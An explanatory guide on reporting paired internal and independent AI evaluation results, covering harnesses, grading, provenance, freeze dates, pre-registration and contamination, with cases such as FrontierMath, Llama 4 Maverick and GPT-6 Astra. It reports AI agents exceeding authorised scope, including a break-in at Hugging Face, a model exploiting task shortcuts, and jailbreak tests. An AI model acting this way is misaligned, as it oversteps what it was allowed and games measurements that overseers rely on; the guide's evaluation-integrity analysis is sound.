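# How to report internal and independent AI evaluation results side by side

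## What are paired evaluation results, and why is a score not enough?

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and scores what it does. Some evaluations measure ability, such as finding flaws in software, and others test for conduct the system's makers do not want, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. The companies that build AI models run many of these tests themselves (internal evaluations) and publish scores when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. Groups that did not build the model, and do not answer to its developer for the result, also test it (independent evaluations). An internal and an independent result are paired when they concern the same model and the same claim about it.

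Such pairs will probably become more common. In late September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary document promising, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. But evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said that no standards govern what their reports include or leave out. NIST, the US measurement institute, similarly wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". So a reader may well find two percentages for one model, from two parties, with little explanation of how either party got its number.

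### From a question to a percentage

The smallest unit of a test is an item, which is one question, task or scenario with a rule for what counts as success. A trial is one attempt by the model at one item. A model's answers vary between attempts, so evaluators often run several trials per item. A run is one pass of a model through the whole test. These terms differ between publications. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls an item a "task". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls it a "test item" and uses "testing run" only for a whole set of evaluations. The network consists of ten governments and similar bodies, including the European Union, that cooperate on testing methods.

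During a trial, the model works inside a harness, the software around it, which provides prompts, tools, memory, retries and a budget of time or computing. The harness matters most in long tasks. OpenAI points out in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a job that it never completes in a simpler one. A grader then decides whether the trial succeeded. The grader can be code, a person, or a second language model that follows written instructions, called the grading prompt.

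Finally, the evaluator divides the number of successes by a denominator, which is the total number of items, trials or runs counted. An item or trial left out of the denominator, for example because the software failed, is called an exclusion. Even with simple counting, an honest evaluator could report different percentages for the same behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials, and calculates its chance of succeeding three times out of three as 0.75³, or about 42%. The agent's chance of succeeding at least once in three trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

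Errors in these steps can change a score substantially. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce published research. A researcher at the company then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so no one could have reproduced the result exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Corrections can also lower a result. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given reliability. It first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in them, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6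 hours. OpenAI, which describes this case, asks that a report include the claim the test was meant to examine and the evidence that the result is valid, alongside the result itself.

### Two kinds of pair

In the simpler kind of pair, both parties run the same items. This checks whether the developer ran the test as described, graded it properly and reported the actual results. Developers do fairly well on this check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared its own results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the scores developers had reported for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most agreed closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

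GPQA is a question-and-answer test, so the harness plays only a small role. On tests where the model has to act, two honest runs can produce different scores. OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 48.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researcher Alejandro Cuadron got about 30% on the same problems, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. OpenAI's harness led the model through fixed steps, while Cuadron's left it freer to plan. This difference could plausibly explain the gap, because a later Epoch analysis found that changing only the harness moved one model's score on that benchmark by up to 11 percentage points and another's by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Even on GPQA, one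 model's result ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing scores in this way to check for faults. It advises outside evaluators to try a few items, see whether the results roughly match the developer's, and investigate any substantial discrepancy, since they may be working with a degraded model. This is sensible advice, but an evaluator who looks for faults only until the numbers match ends up with a figure that is less independent than it appears.

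Agreement on the same items also doesn't show that the score is accurate. The model may have seen the items or their answers in training, or been able to look them up during the test. This is called contamination, and it raises the score for everyone who runs those items, so the outside party will reproduce the inflated score.

In the other kind of pair, each party tests the same claim with its own items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions that the test samples. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate, so its confidence interval (the range of true rates compatible with the observed result, given the number of observations) is wider. NIST found that two models can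 differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence does not show a difference in generalized accuracy. Two parties who run identical items both measure benchmark accuracy, whereas a party with fresh items also tests whether the first result generalizes, which is usually what a buyer or a regulator wants to know.

It helps if the developer sets some of its own items aside, but items from one source tend to share quirks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined harnesses that an automatic search had repeatedly rewritten to raise a score. It attributes 89% of the gain, on average, to overfitting, meaning adaptations that work only on that particular test. Some of the rewritten harnesses contained ready-made solutions, and the most extreme no longer called the language model at all. Such tricks can also succeed on reserved items if the developer produced them the same way as the rest.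 A different author is less likely to produce items that way.

The outside party need not be a specialist evaluator. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for unwanted behaviour, and VentureBeat noted that the aim was not a like-for-like comparison. When the outside party uses fresh test items, a difference between the two results may come from the difficulty of the items, the harness, the part of the claim tested, or chance. Readers mostly have to accept this uncertainty, because two parties seldom report the same test.

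### Why a developer's tests become development tools

Developers write tests largely to improve their products. Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes the test before the product can pass it, then revises the product until it does. New tests should start with a low pass rate and give the team "a hill to climb". Once the product passes nearly everything, the team can use the same items to catch regressions. A team without such tests hears about faults from its customers. Anthropic wanted Claude to search the web when a question called for it and not otherwise, so the team wrote items for both cases, then revised the prompts and the test itself over many rounds.

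This process is legitimate, but a high score at the end of it shows that the team reached its target on its own items, which is weaker evidence about items that nobody worked towards. A team can get such a score without cheating or even seeing the questions. *CoEvoBench* (2026) studied whether AI models can improve other AI systems. The models acting as researchers tried many candidate systems and kept the one that scored best on a "selection" set, whose task statements stayed hidden from them. In one run, the final candidate solved 42 of 51 selection tasks, but only 22 of 51 tasks (43%) in a test set that the operator used once. That was still better than the reference system's 33%, so the improvement was real, but the selection score greatly overstated it. This is a single run, so it illustrates the problem but can't establish a general rate.

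Results are used each time they reach people who could change the model, the test or the scoring, and this use is therefore what matters. A held-out test is one whose items and results the evaluator has kept from the people who built the model. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) says that a test loses this status when its results guide a later revision, because those results become part of development, and that the revised system then needs a new held-out test.

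Outside evaluators also adjust prompts and settings, often to get a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells them to tune on one part of their items, typically 70 to 80%, and to report results only from a separate part. It counts failing to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

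Critics of internal testing often object to who writes the tests. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). In a later opinion piece, *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar appealed to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring what matters once it becomes a target. The objection is a good one when a company presents a development score as a neutral measurement, but it is much weaker once the company states how it used the test.

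A recent case shows what such a statement is for. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the systems and actions its instructions permit. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. How much the 0% shows depends on whether Astra's training targeted scenarios like these. OpenAI's system card for Astra addresses this by explaining how its alignment evaluations relate to training and what they can show about generalisation.

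### An invented example

Scope is also convenient for a worked example because outside groups test it too. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 computer-security tasks in which an agent can reach the stated objective only by breaking the stated scope. Across eight models, adherence ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. A second AI system, acting as judge, found 331 violations that automatic checks had missed.

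The following case is invented, and so is every number in it. A developer claims that its AI assistant stays within its authorised scope, as a written policy of 12 requirements defines it. The developer's own suite of scenarios gives 94%. An outside group writes its own suite for the same claim and gets 80%. This is a pair of the second kind, with different items on each side. The developer fixed the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training) on 20 March. The other facts are these:

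| Invented example | Developer's suite | Outside group's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 94% (188 of 200 scenarios) | 80% (48 of 60 scenarios) |
| Exclusions | 20 of an original 220 scenarios, which crashed | None |
| Runs | 12, on 12 checkpoints; the developer reported the best | 1 |
| Items final from | 10 March | 1 March |
| Grading prompt final from | 25 March | 1 March |
| Policy requirements tested | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

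A reader who sees only "94%" and "80%" can't yet conclude that the developer exaggerated or that the outside group wrote unusually nasty scenarios.

Losing the 20 crashed scenarios may matter little if a server failed at random, but they look more like failures if the assistant caused the crashes by meddling with something outside its scope. A reader therefore needs to know why they crashed and whether the 94% is calculated from a total that includes them. The best score from 12 runs may also be partly luck, and each run gave the developer a chance to learn from the suite, so a reader also needs to know how often the test had been run and who acted on the results.

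The dates matter because each part of an evaluation should have a freeze point, after which no one may change it. The developer changed its grading prompt five days after it had fixed the final checkpoint, so a reader needs to know whether anyone had seen the final model's score before the change, and whether the developer graded all 12 checkpoints with the same prompt. The outside group froze its suite before the developer had finished the model, so no one could have rewritten the grader to suit the result, but the developer could still have seen the scenarios in the meantime. To check that, a reader needs the suite's provenance, the record of who wrote, paid for, saw, ran, graded and published it.

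The suites also differ in size. A rate measured on 60 scenarios is more uncertain than one measured on 200, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

Finally, the two suites differ in coverage, the part of the claim that their items test. They share only six requirements. The developer tests three that the outside group does not, and the outside group tests one that the developer does not, so part of the gap may come from the choice of requirements. Neither suite tests the remaining two requirements.

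## Who wrote, ran and paid for each test?

A report should name who wrote, ran and paid for each test, because different parties may do these jobs. A company can pay for a test whose items it never sees, or run its model on a test that someone else wrote. People tend to call a whole evaluation "independent" or "internal", but a single label doesn't show who did each job.

| Job | How it can bias the result |
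|---|---|
| Writing the items | The author decides what the test covers and how hard it is, and may know which cases the model handles well |
| Paying | The funder decides which tests exist, and the evaluator may hope for another contract |
| Seeing the items beforehand | A developer can train on items it has seen, or use them to choose between versions of a model |
| Choosing the harness and settings | Someone who knows the model well can get more out of it than a stranger can |
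| Running the model | Whoever runs the test can repeat it and report the best attempt |
| Grading | The grader may read unclear answers generously or harshly |
| Approving publication | An unfavourable result may come out late, in softer words, or never |

Developers can have different degrees of access to a test's items. A developer may have the questions without the answers, or it may have neither but host the model, so that every prompt an outside tester sends passes through its servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that research on access has mostly dealt with the developer's security, and argues that evaluators' independence or results are hard to trust when evaluators can't keep their own material private. But a developer can host a model without seeing the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)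 describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### FrontierMath: an outside test that the developer owned

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on it. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. The same day as OpenAI's announcement, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but didn't mention that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.

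OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became widely known through a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which Fortune attributes to an Epoch contractor. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked contractors to sign non-disclosure agreements and not to email each other about the problems. The contractor believed most contributors therefore expected the questions and answers to stay private and only Epoch to run the test.

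Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder, and it asked for this before the November launch and received it before the o3 announcement. Before then, Epoch was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them.

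Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, first called the holdout an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set", but according to Epoch's fuller statement, OpenAI would see the questions and Epoch was still finalising the set. So when OpenAI announced its 25% score, Epoch had no finished holdout set to check it on. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test, according to The Decoder.

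Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Some commenters on LessWrong wanted this in writing, but others saw a larger gap, since OpenAI could keep the promise and still use the problems to choose between experimental models. If it had to send each finished model to Epoch instead, it would get only one score per model, which would help much less in building the next one. Epoch's statements don't establish that OpenAI used the problems to choose between models, but reporting only that "the developer did not train on the test" leaves that possibility open.

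OpenAI's 25% was therefore an internal result on a test that outsiders had written. When Epoch runs the same problems on a Google model, the result is independent of Google, but one of Google's competitors owns the test and has studied it, so any ranking that includes both companies is open to question. Epoch now discloses the arrangement beside the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* names OpenAI as the funder and says that the company has "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark". For a later collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions and promises to offer it on uniform terms rather than exclusively to one buyer.

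### OpenAI and Anthropic: tests written by a competitor

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each using tests it had built for internal use. Each also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Anthropic's score for o3 is therefore an independent result and its score for Claude Opus 4 is an internal one, although both come from the same test and appear in the same charts.

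Anthropic did nearly every job on its side of the exercise with OpenAI. A version of Claude played the user in more than a thousand simulated conversations, which it developed from 250 starting prompts, and Claude Opus 4 then scored how the tested model had behaved (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). The judge couldn't see which model it was scoring, except in rare cases where the model identified itself. This guards against open favouritism, though a judge could still prefer answers that resemble its own. The team warns that the absolute scores mean little because they depend heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of starting prompts, but thinks that clear gaps between models' scores generally reflect real differences.

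The team judged o3 to be as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. The praise for o3 is more convincing, because a company has little reason to overpraise a competitor. Both companies had some reason to be polite, however, because each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, and they exchanged results beforehand. Bowman and colleagues say the exchange was meant to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

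A developer that writes the test items can also put its own model at a disadvantage. One of OpenAI's tests measured whether a model follows its system message (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) when a user tries to talk it out of doing so. Human testers had searched for conversations that worked against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3. OpenAI (2025) explains that this was to be expected, because the testers had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and Claude may have others that the test doesn't cover.

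Settings and grading affected the results too. Anthropic left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools didn't suit the interface that model required. It ran its simulated conversations with Claude's extended reasoning off, whereas OpenAI left Claude's reasoning on in most of its tests. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, in which the tester tries to get a model to abandon its safeguards, Claude did better with reasoning off. In another, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for errors by its automatic grader. Claude's scores in the two reports may therefore reflect different configurations as well as different tests.

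### What a "third party" may have done

A system card may say that a third party assessed the model without saying which of these jobs the third party did. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop AI models, gives third-party assessment three possible purposes:

- Confirmation: outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, but they may also just review how it designed them, or whether its conclusions follow from its evidence.
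- Robustness: outsiders test the developer's claims with methods of their own choosing, or try to break the model's safeguards.
- Supplementation: outside experts, for instance in biosecurity, help the developer to design its internal tests or to get through a busy period.

Different kinds of outside involvement provide very different evidence. An expert who helps write an internal test may improve it a great deal, but the result is still internal if the developer runs and grades the test. A reviewer who reads only the test's design doesn't test the model, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such a review can't catch errors that emerge during actual testing. Rerunning the developer's tests catches those errors but keeps the developer's choice of items. Outsiders choose the test items only in the robustness work, and even there the Forum says that "sufficiently independent" internal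 assessors can take part. It also says that third-party assessments complement rather than replace a developer's internal safety processes.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who share non-public information with outside assessors typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what is published. Readers can therefore seldom tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

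The Forum recommends showing outsiders "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, including to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the assurance they are supposed to give. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company provides, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Both sides have a stake in the question. The Forum's members are the companies that auditors would inspect, while some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, evaluators that might get more work if audits became routine. The case for deep access is still stronger when the aim is to check whether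 a developer's account is true, because an auditor can't test that account using only material the developer has selected.

### Can an evaluator be independent if the developer pays?

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, announced in *AI Evaluator Forum* that a new network of independent evaluation organisations would release a standard for their work. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the network's AEF-1 standard. *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* lists five of its concerns: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information.

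SecureBio then explains how it meets them. It sometimes asks a developer to cover the cost of an assessment, and its public report discloses whether it received funding, but it never accepts money that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and writes its own analysis. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement beside the developer's, so that the developer's summary isn't the only account. Readers have only SecureBio's word for this, but the promises are specific enough that someone who knew otherwise could contradict them.

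Critics doubt that an evaluator can be independent while it relies on the developer. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in, or commissions and pays for them. Developers have reportedly limited what evaluators can learn about a model and demanded results on very short deadlines, and disputes over publication have already begun. The paper also raises the concern that as evaluators move inside companies as "embedded" assessors, people will come to accept evaluation on the companies' terms.

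Evaluators who take no money from developers still depend on them for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may use their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model may lose access or face legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", or legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith.

Without the developer's involvement, there is often no test. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access, and an evaluation that starts after the release is too late to influence it. Funding is also scarce. Epoch approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. A proposal in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic funding as unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. This would make evaluators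 less financially dependent on the particular company they are testing, but the industry would still be paying and each developer would still control access to its models.

The reply justifies accepting money and access, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. A fixed fee agreed before the test gives the developer little power over that one result. The evaluator's hope of being invited to test the next model gives the developer more power, and disclosing this pressure doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want further safeguards, such as standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. For now, a report's most useful disclosure is who could have stopped the evaluator from publishing a bad result.

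### The provenance lines of the invented example

In the invented case of the assistant that is supposed to stay within its authorised scope, the two scores could be accompanied by the following lines, which are also invented.

- Developer's suite, 94%: The developer wrote and paid for the scenarios, chose the harness, ran the assistant, graded its conduct and decided to publish. The staff who trained the assistant could read the scenarios.
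- Outside group's suite, 80%: The outside group wrote the scenarios, chose the harness, ran the assistant through the developer's servers and graded its conduct. The developer paid a fixed fee, agreed before the test. Nobody at the developer saw the scenarios before the test. The developer read the report before publication and could ask the group to remove confidential information, but not results.

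The dates alone didn't show whether the developer had seen the outside group's scenarios before it finished the model. If the provenance line is true, it hadn't. But the scenarios passed through the developer's servers during the test, so the group can't assume they will still be secret when it tests the next version.

The fee doesn't explain the gap between the scores. An evaluator trying to please a client would be tempted to score generously, but the outside group gave the lower score. The group may have had the opposite motive. Evaluators build their reputations partly by finding problems, so a group that wanted a striking result could have written unusually harsh scenarios. Someone would have to read the scenarios to find out whether it did.

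## What has to be frozen, and when?

A report should give a freeze point for every part of an evaluation that someone could have changed after seeing results. An evaluator that rewrites its grading instructions after a test can favour the model without meaning to. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, uses the term "experimental overfitting" for the risk that researchers who get a bad result will keep changing the system, the data, the criteria or the exclusion rules until they get a better one.

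| Part | What a late change can do to the result |
|---|---|
| Items | Dropping or rewriting items that the model failed raises its score |
| Reference answers | Accepting an answer that the model happened to give turns a failure into a success |
| Grading prompt | A looser definition of success can change many verdicts at once |
| Harness | More retries, better tools or a larger budget may let the model finish tasks it had failed |
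| Exclusion rule | Reclassifying failures as software faults removes them from the denominator |
| Pass threshold | Lowering the pass mark from 95% to 90% lets a model with 94% pass, although its score is the same |
| Model checkpoint | Another version may do better on this test and worse elsewhere, and may not be the version on sale |

A late change can bias a score even when it corrects a real mistake. Suppose that in the invented example the assistant first passed 182 of the developer's 200 scenarios, or 91%, but the grader had wrongly failed six scenarios and wrongly passed six others. These mistakes cancel out, so 91% is the right score. The developer then rereads the failures, finds the six wrong ones and rewrites the grading prompt to fix them. The score rises to 188 of 200, or 94%. Each correction was justified, but the score is now less accurate because nobody reread the passes.

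A late choice of harness can change a score far more. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the foundation that runs the test will publish both results from now on. A developer that saw both scores before choosing its harness would have an obvious reason to choose the more powerful one.

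### The best order of dates

The following order gives the most protection:

1. The evaluator fixes the claim, the method for writing items, the grading prompt, the harness, the exclusion rule and the pass threshold.
2. The developer fixes the checkpoint.
3. The evaluator writes the items, or brings out items it has kept secret.
4. The evaluator runs the test, grades it and publishes the result.

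The evaluator has to fix the rules before it learns how the model behaves, so that it can't fit them to that model. The developer also has to freeze the checkpoint before the test items appear, because it could otherwise train towards them.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) followed an unusually strict version of the first two steps. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) On 25 March 2026, after a pilot on 14 existing models, the researchers fixed their datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and criteria for which future models would count. They later tested six models that met those criteria. They couldn't have chosen settings to suit those models' results, because the models didn't exist yet. A developer could still train on the datasets in the meantime if they are public, so the third step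 matters too.

The order also has to be followed after a bad result. *Aegix Pulse* limited in advance how many times its system could be modified and kept every failed attempt on record.

### Pre-registration

Readers must take the evaluator's word for these dates unless someone else records them. In pre-registration, researchers deposit their plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, or publish a cryptographic hash of it if the plan has to stay secret.

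Clinical trials are the model for freezing an evaluation plan in advance. Drug developers had a strong incentive to show that their drugs worked, and evidence of side effects or ineffectiveness often stayed hidden, according to Carro, Burnell and colleagues in *PREP-Eval*. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a trial's methods and analysis plan before it starts. Suppose a trial registers survival after one year as its main outcome, but the published article leads with a fall in blood pressure. The drug may well lower blood pressure, but anyone who compares the two documents can see the switch and ask about survival. An AI developer could make the same kind of switch by planning to report a score across all its scenarios and then publishing only the score for coding.

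PREP-Eval is a proposal to bring this practice to AI evaluation. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect any data. At the end of the sixth, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They may register privately, for example with a review board. Public registration makes it harder to pass off a finished study as a planned one, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan that an evaluator who has already collected the data can't make.

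The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators should review and approve even the draft reports of results before they start work with the model. Drafting the report with blanks for the numbers makes it harder to change the headline later.

Carro and colleagues answer two common objections to pre-registration, that it takes too much work up front and that it prevents exploration. They reply that the work prevents serious surprises, such as finding out too late that a test has too few items for the planned analysis, and that evaluators may still explore and depart from the plan, provided they say so. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of prediction systems, logged 147 amendments, each with a record of its verification. Logging them all is honest, but few readers will check 147 amendments, so a report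 should identify the ones that affected the main result.

Carro and colleagues also say that their protocol doesn't suit evaluations with very short timelines. This exemption is awkward because a developer that tests a model days before launch has both a short timeline and a strong reason to prefer one result to another. The evidence for the protocol is also thin so far. Carro and colleagues applied it to five existing studies after the fact and to one hypothetical case. These applications can't show how evaluators would behave if they had to follow the protocol.

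*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* points out that pre-registration does not guarantee that a study measures what it is supposed to measure. The practice also seems to be rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, found its pre-registration field filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks, according to Manifund's *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a tool that records such commitments. A low number helps the pitch's case, but no source suggests that the practice is common.

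### Llama 4 Maverick: the tested model and the released model

A score describes only the version of the model that was tested. In April 2025 Meta entered its new Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The entry came second, behind a Google model, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had tuned this version, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", for conversation. The version Meta released to the public lacked the entry's chatty, emoji-filled style. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the public version came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking.

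Meta doesn't seem to have broken an explicit rule, since *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. Meta had also labelled the entry as experimental, but many users assumed the ranking described the model they could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also updated its policies and released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could see what the voters had preferred.

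Yann LeCun later gave a more damaging account when Heikkilä interviewed him for the Financial Times, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, as he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had raised its scores by choosing different models for different tests. LeCun was leaving to start his own company, and Meta had denied in 2025 that it had boosted its scores by testing an internal version.

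If LeCun is right, Meta's scores didn't all come from the same model. Suppose one version scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in coding, and another scores the reverse. A developer that picks the better version for each test can report 80% on both, although neither version achieved that. A report should therefore identify the exact checkpoint behind each score, give its settings, and state whether customers can get that checkpoint with those settings.

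### The GPT-6 Astra launch table

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in a post that compared its scores with those of other models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, went through archived copies of that post. OpenAI first published it shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time and then withdrew it, for a reason that the company would not disclose but said was unrelated to the scores. When the post came back, five metrics had changed, and by the next day some had changed again. Here are the hallucination rates (how often a model makes things up, so lower is better) and the results on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest level:

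| Result | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (Astra's predecessor) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

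Some changes raised other models' scores. Two of Anthropic's models gained between one and two points on a health test. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a computer-security test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then considered restoring the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Astra's own coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, harness and run, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the performance available to users. Such variation could easily explain the coding score, but it is a poorer explanation for a hallucination rate that halves and then returns to exactly 4.2%, which looks more like someone replacing a figure and then putting the old one back. The FrontierMath percentages are all consistent with a 41-problem set, so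 Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% would amount to four problems. That drop still doubled Astra's lead over Fable 5.1, from 9.8 to 19.6 percentage points.

Outside experts disagreed about how suspicious to be. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, said that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers, and that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because the checkpoint, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. If OpenAI had done so in the table, readers could have found the revisions without archived copies and judged the reason for each one.

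### Training cut-offs and contamination checks

Freezing the items doesn't help if the model has already learned them. A report should therefore give the date of the items beside the model's training cut-off, the date of the latest material in its training data. An item dates from the day its question or answer first became public anywhere. A programming task based on a bug fixed publicly in 2022 dates from 2022, even if the benchmark came out in 2024.

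Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises evaluators to "keep the task window ahead of the model", meaning that tasks should be newer than the model's training data. Even newer tasks aren't fully safe, because a model with web access can look up answers during the test, and a developer may keep training a model on newer material after its advertised cut-off. When an old and a new model take the same public test, only the new one may have had the chance to see it in training, and part of its lead may come from that.

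If the items are older than the cut-off, evaluators can look for signs of contamination, but these checks are weak. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) reworded public questions in two ways each, keeping the facts and answer the same. A model that had memorised the published wording should do better on the original. They tested five open models on two public benchmarks and found no such advantage.

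Opoku and Banahene then measured how much this kind of check can miss by deliberately training four models on the published wording of 100 mathematics questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 percentage points compared with questions left out of the training. It also rose by 19 points on reworded versions that the models had never seen. The check compares accuracy on the original and reworded versions, so it detects only the difference of about 6 points. They estimate that the check misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%, so it might miss all of it.

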